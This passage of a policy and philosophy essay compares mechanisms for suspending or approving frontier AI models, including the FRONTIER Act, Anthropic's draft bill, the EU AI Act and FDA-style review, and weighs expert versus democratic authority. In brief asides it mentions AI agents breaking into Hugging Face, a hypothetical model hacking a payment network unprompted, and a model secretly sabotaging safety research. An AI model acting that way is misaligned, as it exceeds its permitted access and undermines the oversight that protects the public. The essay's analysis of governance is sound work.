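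One advantage of giving the decision to a judge is that the White House can pressure a cabinet secretary more easily than a judge. Another is that a judge has to hear the government's case before stopping a deployment. Anthropic also has its own reasons for wanting this, since the export controls on Mythos and Fable interrupted access from June 12 until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The disadvantage is that a dangerous model stays in use while Commerce prepares its case.

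### What the states require

State laws concentrate on what developers must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to suspend a model and does not require developers to hire an outside evaluator.

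Supporters of SB 53 see its disclosures as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, argues that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence legislators need. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

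Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act follow the Californian model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that nearly all require a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and measures to reduce severe risks. RAISE brings a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents into state law too, though it applies to developers.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 called for the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and the state's AB 1405 called for a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill originally included a way for auditors to send warnings to an official who could stop a model.

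The FRONTIER Act would override much of this. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. State attorneys general could still sue developers, but under the federal rules. In the announcement by Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters welcomed uniform standards in place of fifty different ones. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

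### The bills in December 2026

None of the federal proposals has become law. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November, Saxena reported. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

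Trahan is preparing a new version, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Trahan may need fewer Republican votes, but President Trump can still veto a bill.

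In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on their own bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Semafor reported in September that the labs and advocacy groups were already commenting on the senators' unreleased draft. Cruz said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* that he now hopes for agreement in the next Congress.

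Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give a different authority, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the power to intervene at a later point. According to Crowell & Moring's survey, the Secretary could order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Developers would have to keep their systems technically capable of being shut down, a capability that any suspension order depends on.

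AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not settled what the core of a bill should be or whether it should override state laws. Continuous independent evaluation was among the leading proposals.

### One warning under three procedures

Suppose an evaluator is working inside a very large American developer that plans to release a new model next week. The company's staff already use the model as an agent with internet access. On Monday the evaluator concludes that the model could, without human direction, break into a national payment network and cause well over $1 billion in property damage. The evaluator considers the danger imminent and the company's safeguards inadequate.

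Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator has to warn the Secretary of Commerce by Thursday. The Secretary could do nothing, or could issue a provisional order the same day without first hearing from the developer. The order could cover the staff's agents as well as next week's release. The developer would have to obey immediately, and might wait six weeks before any judge could consider whether the order was justified.

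Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have to warn Commerce by Thursday too. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge. If the judge ruled within a day, the result might be the same as under the FRONTIER Act, but if the case took two weeks, the company could release the model in the meantime.

Under the EU AI Act, the evaluator could not issue a qualified alert. If the scientific panel heard of the danger and sent one on Tuesday, the Commission could start asking questions. But it would have little power over the staff's agents, because the Act's rules concern models that developers place on the European market and exempt research and testing before that point. The Commission also could not prevent a release in the United States. Its power to restrict or recall the model would matter only if the developer brought it to Europe.

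| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may warn | The scientific panel | A licensed evaluator, which must warn | A registered evaluator, which must warn |
| Who receives the warning | The AI Office | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commerce Department |
| Threshold for warning | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, with inadequate precautions | Imminent risk with the same casualty and damage figures, from three listed causes |
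| Deadline for warning | None | 72 hours from the determination | 72 hours |
| Who can stop the model | The Commission | The Secretary | A federal judge |
| Does the order cover internal use? | Doubtful before the model reaches the EU market | Yes | Yes |
| Court review | EU courts | Mostly after a final order | A judge decides before any suspension |

If the evaluator instead expected $300 million in damage and no deaths, and the model were already on sale in Europe, neither American text would require a warning within the 72-hour deadline or allow a suspension under its own procedure. The Commission could still investigate and ask the developer to withdraw the model if it considered the risk serious enough at EU level. Other federal powers would remain available under the FRONTIER Act, which restricts them only when the ground for using them is an imminent catastrophic risk. If CNA's account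 of Anthropic's draft is accurate, the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies is broader and might leave no federal body able to stop the model.

### High thresholds, and a company's hand in writing them

The American thresholds, such as 50 deaths, measure the harm that a model might cause, so an order could come before it hurt anyone. They are still high. Business Today points out that none of this year's known incidents caused damage on that scale. However, an incident that does little harm may reveal a risk of something much worse. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to property or its loss but not falls in the value of shares, so its definition of damage may exclude some of the cost of a cyberattack. An attack that stopped payments for a day could cost businesses billions in lost sales without destroying $1 billion worth of property.

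The requirement that the risk be imminent is probably a bigger problem than the numbers. A model can be dangerous for months before any particular attack is imminent, and if thieves copy its weights, an order to the developer comes too late. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill would fine a developer for refusing an evaluator access or failing to respond to its report. It doesn't directly penalise a developer that responds but leaves the weakness in place, though Commerce's regulations could sometimes require corrections.

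Defenders of high thresholds can reply that suspension is an extraordinary power. A Secretary could take a company's main product off the market for weeks without a judge's approval, and an administration could use a vaguer power against a company it disliked. This is a good reason to make suspension difficult, but not to give the Secretary so few lesser powers. The Secretary can limit an emergency order to particular users or uses, but must find the same imminent catastrophe even to do that. The senators' proposal to let Commerce demand proof of reasonable precautions would partly fill this gap without letting officials shut down a product on suspicion alone.

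The News International raises a different concern about Anthropic's draft, that a company helped write a law that would regulate it. The casualty and damage figures are weak evidence of self-dealing, because they closely resemble those in SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, and Trahan and Obernolte had used them before Politico reported on the draft.

Anthropic's interests are easier to see in the other changes. The draft replaces an order from the Secretary with an application to a judge. It also seems narrower than the company's earlier proposal. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's framework identified four catastrophic risks, including AI that accelerates AI development. The draft does not include that risk among the grounds for suspension, and it also omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

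Anthropic also wrote in the framework that Congress should override state law only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Whether the draft meets this condition is debatable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* relays a Punchbowl report, from unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic held up the senators' bill. The company reportedly opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions but pushed for compulsory public disclosure of risks, so it was not simply arguing for less regulation. If the report is right, Anthropic had enough influence to delay a bill that three senior senators were close to introducing. That is a reason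 to examine its preferred wording closely. Because the people who would bear the risks rarely have a draft bill to circulate, it is also a reason to listen to them just as carefully.

### Can the authority judge a warning?

Commerce Secretaries usually come from business or politics, and few federal judges have experience in machine learning. An official who can't assess an evaluator's evidence may simply accept the warning, which effectively gives the evaluator a veto without the accountability a veto should carry. Or the official may trust the developer, which knows its model best and has the most to lose from an order. Either way, the division of labour between evaluators who warn and officials who decide would be mostly formal.

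*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that the institution that would have to do this work is weak. The bill's text supports this criticism. It creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a definition, as an official whom the Secretary appoints, and then gives this official most of the regulatory work. The bill provides no budget for the office, does not require it to hire technical staff, and authorises fees only to cover the cost of registering developers. It does not mention the government's existing testing centre.

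The department also has problems that expertise would not solve. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The department says it followed proper procedure in the smuggling case that prompted much of the criticism. Whatever the inquiry finds, it shows why one official should not decide alone on a company's most valuable product.

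A reasonable reply is that the authority can assess a warning without repeating the evaluator's experiments. A judge who cannot perform a DNA test can still ask how the laboratory did it, whether another laboratory got the same result, and what the other side's expert thinks. The FRONTIER Act makes some of this possible. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to reproduce a finding, and the developer can see and contest the evidence at its hearing. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model.

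These provisions are less reassuring in an emergency. A provisional order can come before anyone in government has prepared a technical assessment. Even a final order requires an assessment only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, so a Secretary who publishes no methods can issue a final order without an assessment.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They also have secure facilities and staff with experience in cybersecurity. Congress could attach similar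 advisers to the Commerce Secretary or the court, although a second assessment might take too long if a threat were imminent.

Expert advice would not help if an official disregarded it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary's regular reports to Congress to list the orders issued, but not the warnings that led to no order. State attorneys general who opt in could receive copies of evaluators' referrals, which would make a warning harder to suppress, but they could not issue the emergency order themselves.

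## The view that a specialist body should approve each deployment

One way to deal with an official who misjudges or ignores a warning is to give the decision to specialists. A developer would send an expert body its evidence that a new model is safe, and could not deploy the model until the body approved it. Writers on AI often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the example to follow.

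### The argument from expertise

The strongest case for specialist authority runs roughly as follows:

1. Some harms that a frontier model could cause are irreversible. Nobody can call back a virus that has spread, or a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.
2. Few people can tell in advance whether a model is likely to cause such harm.
3. Many of those who can tell work for developers, which profit from a launch and would bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. This gives them a reason to read unclear evidence optimistically.
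4. Elected bodies act too slowly to judge each new model.
5. When a decision could do irreversible harm to other people, it should belong to those who can judge it best and do not profit from the answer.
6. Therefore a standing body of specialists, independent of developers, should decide before each deployment.

The first premise is true of some deployments and much less true of others. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic's customers found when the export controls interrupted access to Mythos and Fable, but it can't switch off a model whose weights it has published. Supporters can reply that a few hours may be enough for a disaster, and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any public release. But preventing such a break-in would require approval before internal use, and perhaps before some tests, which is a much heavier burden than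 checking finished products.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe a "pacing" problem, in which politicians and bureaucracies lag behind industry innovation. Their own proposal illustrates the lag. They first released it in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI's GPT-2, and a law journal published the current version in 2026. Slow legislatures are a reason to have someone permanently in charge, but that person could be a minister with good advisers.

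So the case for specialists depends mostly on the fifth premise, the step from who judges best to who should decide. Joseph Raz and Jason Brennan offer two ways to defend it.

### Raz: authority as a service

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that philosophers distinguish theoretical authority from practical authority. A theoretical authority's statements, such as a doctor's diagnosis, are reasons to believe something, while a practical authority's directives are reasons to do something. An evaluator who publishes a report claims theoretical authority, and a body that approves deployments claims practical authority as well.

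In 1986, the legal philosopher Raz set out his normal justification thesis, which holds that one person normally has authority over another if the other would probably act better on the reasons she already has by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a hiker crossing a glacier with a guide already has good reason to avoid crevasses, and she will avoid more of them by obeying the guide than by relying on her own judgment.

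Raz adds that a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives it, which he calls the dependence thesis. He also holds that a directive replaces some of that person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. If the hiker weighed each of the guide's orders against her hunches about the snow, she would reintroduce the mistakes the guide was there to prevent. This applies only to matters within the guide's authority, which do not include how she votes.

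A developer has its own reasons to avoid helping to kill people and to give customers something useful. Suppose it finishes twenty models, two of which would cause a catastrophe. On its own, the developer would stop one. An approval body would stop both, but would also wrongly hold back three safe models. If a catastrophe means thousands of deaths, the developer does better by obeying the body. If the body wrongly held back fifteen models and the catastrophe were a costly computer failure, the developer might do better to ignore it. The dependence thesis also requires the body to count the value of a useful model, because that is among the developer's reasons.

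On this account, a body has authority only over questions it judges better than the developer does. A body that knew more than the developer about pathogens but less about the developer's training runs would have authority over the biological risk, but not over whether training had made the model deceptive.

In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani examines conditions that Raz later added. One is that acting rightly must matter more than deciding for oneself. For example, a matchmaker with an excellent record still has no authority over whom anyone marries. A company deciding whether to expose strangers to a lethal risk has a much weaker claim to make its own mistakes than a person choosing a spouse, so an approval body easily meets this condition.

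Such a body has more trouble meeting the condition that Placani criticises, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Everyone learns of the body's error if it approves a model that then causes a disaster, but no one may ever discover the error if it refuses a safe model, because that model stays off the market. A developer therefore sees only part of the record it needs to decide whether obeying is wise.

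Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's thesis supplies reasons of the wrong kind. For example, the neighbours would do better to obey the engineer who noticed the cracked balcony, but she has no right to command them. David Estlund similarly objects to expert rule because knowing better does not make anyone the boss. Raz accepted in *The Problem of Authority* that his account may look too thin, though he modified and defended it. The objection seems right about the engineer. It is weaker against an approval body set up by a legislature, because the statute would give the body its right to command, and Raz's thesis would explain why the legislature had good reason to pass the statute.

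### Brennan: a right to competent decisions

Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, defends a competence principle in *Against Democracy* (2016). According to this principle, it is presumptively unjust to forcibly take away people's life, liberty or property, or to forcibly and seriously damage their prospects, as a result of a decision made by an incompetent body, or made incompetently or in bad faith. His central example is a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant because the jurors dislike him. The jury wrongs the defendant even if he happens to be guilty.

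If a company's directors approve a launch after a short presentation by the sales team, and none of them has read the evaluators' report, then on Brennan's reasoning the people they exposed to the risk have a complaint even if the model turns out to be harmless. This stretches his principle, which concerns political power, because a company does not coerce people as a state does. But the directors imposed a risk on people who had no chance to refuse it, which is similar enough to make the comparison useful.

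The principle applies more directly to regulators. A Commerce Secretary who suspended a model on a hunch would wrong the developer, and so would specialists who suspended one based on tests that could not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Brennan's principle rules out incompetent decision-makers but gives no basis for choosing among competent ones. A Secretary who listened carefully to good advisers could satisfy it. Brennan goes further, arguing that societies should be willing to try epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, if it would produce better government than democracy does. The competence principle alone does not establish the fifth premise, though it counts against leaving the decision to executives who are in a hurry.

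### Safe before sale

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, sets out the most developed public version of prior approval. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see how far FDA oversight would suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. It concluded that these models are at least as complex as medical devices in the FDA's highest-risk class and may pose equally severe risks.

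A regulator would place an "approval gate" just before a model became widely available. To get through it, the developer would submit the results of:

- audits by third parties and by its own staff;
- red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- tests in a sandbox, meaning small-scale use under realistic but controlled conditions.

The developer would have to prove the model safe, so a lack of evidence would count against release. In uncertain cases, the regulator would consult a committee that included independent experts, consumers and industry. A company that wanted to use an approved model in a critical setting, such as an energy system, would also need approval from that sector's regulator.

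The proposal defers setting a standard for approval. Until adequate benchmarks exist, the institute suggests that regulators base approval on transparency and "exploratory evidence". This is a sensible way to learn, but a developer could hand over every document and still not know what would count as safe enough. The institute also admits that high compliance costs could favour large companies, and that a regulator might rely too much on industry's expertise. It wants AI regulators to have budgets like those in other safety-critical fields. Its British examples are the Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with around £90 million and 700 staff.

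The proposed approval would come too late for internal deployment. Developers would have to notify the regulator of large training runs, which would give it some warning, but their staff could use a model before anyone had approved it.

The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, doubts that deployment is the right point to require approval. It thinks FDA-style review works best on particular applications, because nobody can list in advance all the harms that a general-purpose model might cause. It still sees the appeal of review before sale, because manufacturers then have to prove safety, whereas enforcement after the fact often comes too late to repair the harm.

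This objection is strong against a regulator that promises to make models safe in general, but weaker against one that looks only for a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Such a regulator could use a short list and leave discrimination or bad medical advice to others.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include the system's code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

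The department would test a system and give the developer a report on its risks. This resembles licensing, but the bill sets no pass mark and includes no decision to approve. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did terribly in every test, but it could not release even a harmless model if it withheld its training data. The bill sets no time limit for testing. "Deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody, so internal use would need no clearance.

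The senators left licensing for later. Their bill would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill had not become law by February 2026 and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

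### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give much of the work to private regulators. They think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards lack democratic authority because choices about acceptable harm are political.

Under their plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and audits them afterwards. Each developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The plan does not require approval for each deployment, but a government could add it to the services developers must buy, or a regulator could include it in its rules.

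Developers can choose their regulator, so they might choose the most lenient one. The earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) argues that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve public goals, since the government would hold them all to the same outcomes. This works for self-driving cars, because accidents happen often enough to count. It works badly for catastrophes, because ten private regulators could all report none for years, and a government couldn't tell from this which were careless.

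Staffing is another difficulty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the idea, expects private regulators to need people from the frontier companies, some of whom may still have a financial stake in those companies. It suggests making staff sell these stakes and keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards.

The main proposals of 2026 rely less on routine approval. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, a developer can deploy unless somebody intervenes, and the blocking powers that British MPs and US senators have discussed could work the same way.

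### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He writes mainly about central banks, but his answer applies to any agency that legislators insulate from day-to-day politics.

The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* rejects the argument that expertise justifies delegating decisions to an agency. It accepts that an agency needs expertise, but points out that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. It argues that a better reason to delegate is that politicians struggle to keep certain promises. A government may sincerely want low inflation and still cut interest rates before an election. A central banker who does not face voters, and whose reputation depends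 on keeping inflation low, finds it easier to resist doing so.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints Tucker's seven conditions for handing a task to an independent agency.

**The goal can be specified.** This condition is the hardest for frontier AI to meet. Tucker wants legislators to set an objective that outsiders can monitor, because otherwise the agency decides its own purpose. He criticises American mandates such as the requirement that charges be "just and reasonable". An instruction to approve only "safe" models would be just as vague, and so is the FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

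Tucker faced a similar problem in finance. He could not find a measurable goal for managing the credit cycle, so he proposed one based on resilience. The financial system should keep providing its core services under stress, and politicians should decide or approve how much stress it must withstand. Congress could likewise set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe and have an agency keep models below it.

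Congress would have difficulty checking whether an agency kept risk within the limit it was set, because a decade without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence. If Congress allowed a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, an agency that met this limit would have about a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one. An agency that let the risk rise to ten times the limit would still have about a 90% chance.

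Legislators could set targets for things that are easier to observe, such as how long a model's safeguards withstand expert attack. China already uses numerical targets for a different purpose. Under a Chinese standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Anyone with the questions can check the result. But Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality of the systems remains unknown, and a pass is useful only if the test measures the danger. An agency could be accountable for applying such targets, while Congress would remain responsible for choosing the right ones.

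**Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.** Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, just as nobody, Tucker observes, seriously calls for more financial crises. People agree much less about how many useful products to give up for a small reduction in risk. The condition therefore holds for a narrow mandate to prevent mass casualties but probably fails for a broad one.

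**Politicians would find it hard to commit to the policy.** Frontier AI meets this condition better than the others. A government that has promised to stop dangerous models will come under pressure to relent when a leading company says it will lose the market if it is delayed. The contest among White House figures over Mythos and Fable suggests how open such decisions are to lobbying.

An agency can stop domestic companies from releasing a model, but not foreign companies, and it can do little about weights that are already public. Its approvals are also only as reliable as its tests. There are experts outside the agency, including at METR and Apollo Research, but many depend on developers for access.

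An agency that approves each deployment would hold considerable political power. Its approval of a model can decide which company leads a market and which workers face competition from the model. Even if Congress told the agency to ignore these effects and consider only catastrophic risk, it could still hold back the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

**The legislature can oversee the agency.** Tucker complains that bank supervisors keep their findings about individual banks secret, so legislators cannot hold the supervisors to account until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime. An AI agency would have to protect trade secrets and information about weapons, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make much of the testing classified. Congressional committees could see the results in private, but they would need staff who understood them.

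**Society can give the officials enough esteem to keep them doing their job.** Scientists care what other scientists think of them, so their peers' esteem helps. It helps less if the most admired jobs in the field are at the companies the agency regulates.

A general power to decide whether AI models are safe would fail several of these conditions. An agency that applied published standards to a few catastrophic risks would come closer to meeting them, if Congress set the standards and changed them when they proved wrong. Tucker says that agencies that could meet his principles but do not yet do so have a "remediable legitimacy problem".

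He also thinks power in such an agency should lie with a committee whose members have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and that no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary is one official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, and so would be a poor choice to hold a power of approval.

Even a well-designed committee would sometimes face a danger that legislators had not foreseen. For example, a model might pass every biological and cyber standard, but its evaluators might find that it was secretly sabotaging safety research. Under Tucker's rule for emergencies, an agency at the limit of its powers cannot extend them itself. The legislature, or elected ministers using powers it has given them, must decide whether to extend those powers. The decision about that model would therefore go back to politicians, who would need the specialists'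 advice and might have very little time.

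## The democratic case against rule by specialists

Tucker would send a decision back to politicians when an agency reaches the limit of its powers. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, asks why the agency's specialists should have any power over others. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what should be done. But he denies that knowing better gives those people a right to rule, and he calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy.

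Estlund contrasts politics with medicine. A surgeon knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must have some other basis. The same would be true of an evaluator body with a veto, because although a developer might have agreed to its terms, the people who would bear the risk of a release, or lose the benefits of a blocked one, would not have.

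### Estlund: a claim to rule must be acceptable

Estlund's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Political power over people needs a justification that every "qualified" point of view can accept.
2. Whichever group claims to know best, some qualified points of view will doubt that it does.
3. Therefore the group's knowledge cannot justify its power, even if the knowledge is real.

A point of view can be qualified and still be wrong. Estlund imagines that the pope really knows God's will. An atheist who doubts this is mistaken, but she isn't crazy or vicious, so the state may not coerce her on the basis of Catholic doctrine. By contrast, someone who thinks his race should rule the others cannot defeat a justification by rejecting it.

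The second premise is weak if evaluators claim only that they can measure what a model does, since nobody can sensibly deny that a virologist knows more about viruses than most people. But a body that approves releases also has to decide how much medical progress to give up for a little more safety, and a reasonable person can doubt that the virologist is wiser about that.

Estlund still cares about competence. He points out that if only fairness mattered, a government could toss a coin instead of holding an election, since everyone would have equal influence if no one had any. His analogy is a jury trial, where a verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation tend to produce correct verdicts. Similarly, an order to delay an AI model could bind a developer who was right that the model was safe, if the procedure behind the order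 tended to reach good decisions and was generally acceptable. An official who ignored evaluators' evidence would make the procedure less reliable and so weaken the developer's duty to obey.

### The objection from shared bias

Estlund's worry about how to pick the wise comes from an earlier essay, *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), on which he based a chapter of the book. John Stuart Mill had proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund grants that education helps people to rule wisely, but not that the educated would therefore rule more wisely than everyone else, because they might share some fault that cancels the benefit. If the people who sought education were also more racist, for example, giving them more votes might make decisions worse.

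Estlund argues that people could still reasonably object to rule by the educated even if the group were chosen to match the population by race, class and gender. A doubter might suspect the group of a bias that no one can measure in practice, such as hidden sexism, or of a harmful trait that goes along with education and that nobody has thought of yet. She may be wrong, but he thinks the history of privileged groups makes her doubt reasonable, and under his first premise a reasonable doubt is enough.

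Even if everyone agreed on who knew most, those people might be biased without intending it. Landa and Pevnick (2019) distinguish this objection from the simpler one that people will disagree about who is wise. Ingham and Wiens generalise the bias objection in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, arguing that choosing people for their observed competence can itself bias the group.

There are few frontier AI evaluators, and one of them, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many evaluators have similar technical training, took up the work because they worried about catastrophe, and depend on a few funders. Suppose Congress chose nine of them by examination to approve releases, and balanced the panel by sex, race and region. A nurse who wanted a model that reads scans more accurately could suspect that people who have spent years thinking about human extinction would give her patients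 too little weight. Someone whose town had lost its water supply to hackers might instead suspect that specialists who admire the developers' work, and may want jobs with them, would approve models that are too dangerous.

Catastrophes are so rare that it is hard to tell whether the panel is too strict or too lax. Estlund's worry about hidden bias is therefore more serious here than in most fields with expert regulators.

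Estlund's argument would be too strong if it ruled out every unequal distribution of power. He says he isn't sure he would reject the greater power of elected legislators, appointed officials and judges, which leaves room for a regulator. On his argument, the victims of an injustice also can't claim more power on the grounds that they understand it best, since they too might share a bias. People harmed by an AI system may deserve a special hearing, but the reason has to be something other than their better understanding, such as fairness.

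### Lafont and Lazar: deference and explanation

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that people cannot govern themselves if they must defer blindly to someone else's decisions. In *A militant defence of democracy*, she calls proposals to give experts the power to make those decisions "expertocratic shortcuts". They might bring better policies sooner, but citizens would have to live under rules that no one had persuaded them to accept.

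*Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy* replies to Lafont that deference to technical experts need not be blind, because people can give reasons for trusting them. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, adds that there are many reasonable ways to use other people's judgment without surrendering to it or waiting for everyone to agree. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can still ask how many of his patients recovered and get a second opinion.

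In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) distinguishes political blind deference from reflective and informational kinds. An evaluator's veto raises the problem of political deference most directly, because people would have to live with a decision they could not contest, whereas they would remain free to disagree with an evaluator that only publishes reports. Lafont's objection is therefore strong against a body that makes final decisions in secret, and fairly weak against one that publishes its reasons and whose decisions a legislature can reverse.

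Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on the power of computational systems, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that authority depends partly on people knowing, or reasonably believing, that those who exercise it are entitled to do so. Those with power therefore owe public explanations to the political community as a whole, as well as, or even before, to the individuals affected. They don't have to explain every decision, but they must generally be able to give the community explanations or the materials to construct them.

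Lazar writes about using computer systems to govern people, for example by policing what they post online. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), he thinks those responsible for these systems must show their decision rules and also show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that it can reach the right decisions for the right reasons.

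A body that approved AI releases would also be governing people, so it is reasonable to ask it to publish its standard, show that its tests measure the danger they are meant to measure, and be able to show that it had not refused a model for some unstated reason. A classified standard, such as the one under Executive Order 14409, makes this very difficult. But Lazar's argument also applies to developers who want to keep the decision. A company whose model determines what hundreds of millions of people can find out has power over them too, and owes them an explanation.

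### Brennan's and Himmelreich's replies

Brennan, who defends the competence principle, agrees that expertise alone does not give someone authority over others. Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his answer to Estlund, which is that an epistocrat need not claim that it does. The epistocrat can argue instead that people who would decide badly should not have power over others. A hospital that stops a drunk surgeon from operating, for example, doesn't claim the right to choose his patients' treatment.

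This answer works, but like the competence principle, it doesn't show that an evaluator such as METR should decide in place of a company's directors. *Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority can make up for someone else's unreliability only if obeying the expert doesn't bring very similar problems. The prospect of profit may cause a developer to misjudge a release, but giving evaluators the decision gains little if their shared outlook would lead them to misjudge it just as badly.

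Brennan also answers the objection from shared bias in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* He argues that unequal representation is not unfair in itself, and that some forms of epistocracy would not harm disadvantaged people in the way the objection claims. *Estlund on Epistocracy* similarly argues that Estlund overlooks some plausible epistocratic views. Both replies are partly persuasive. A narrow power to stop models that help people make biological weapons, for instance, is much less likely to favour one social class than a general power to make laws.

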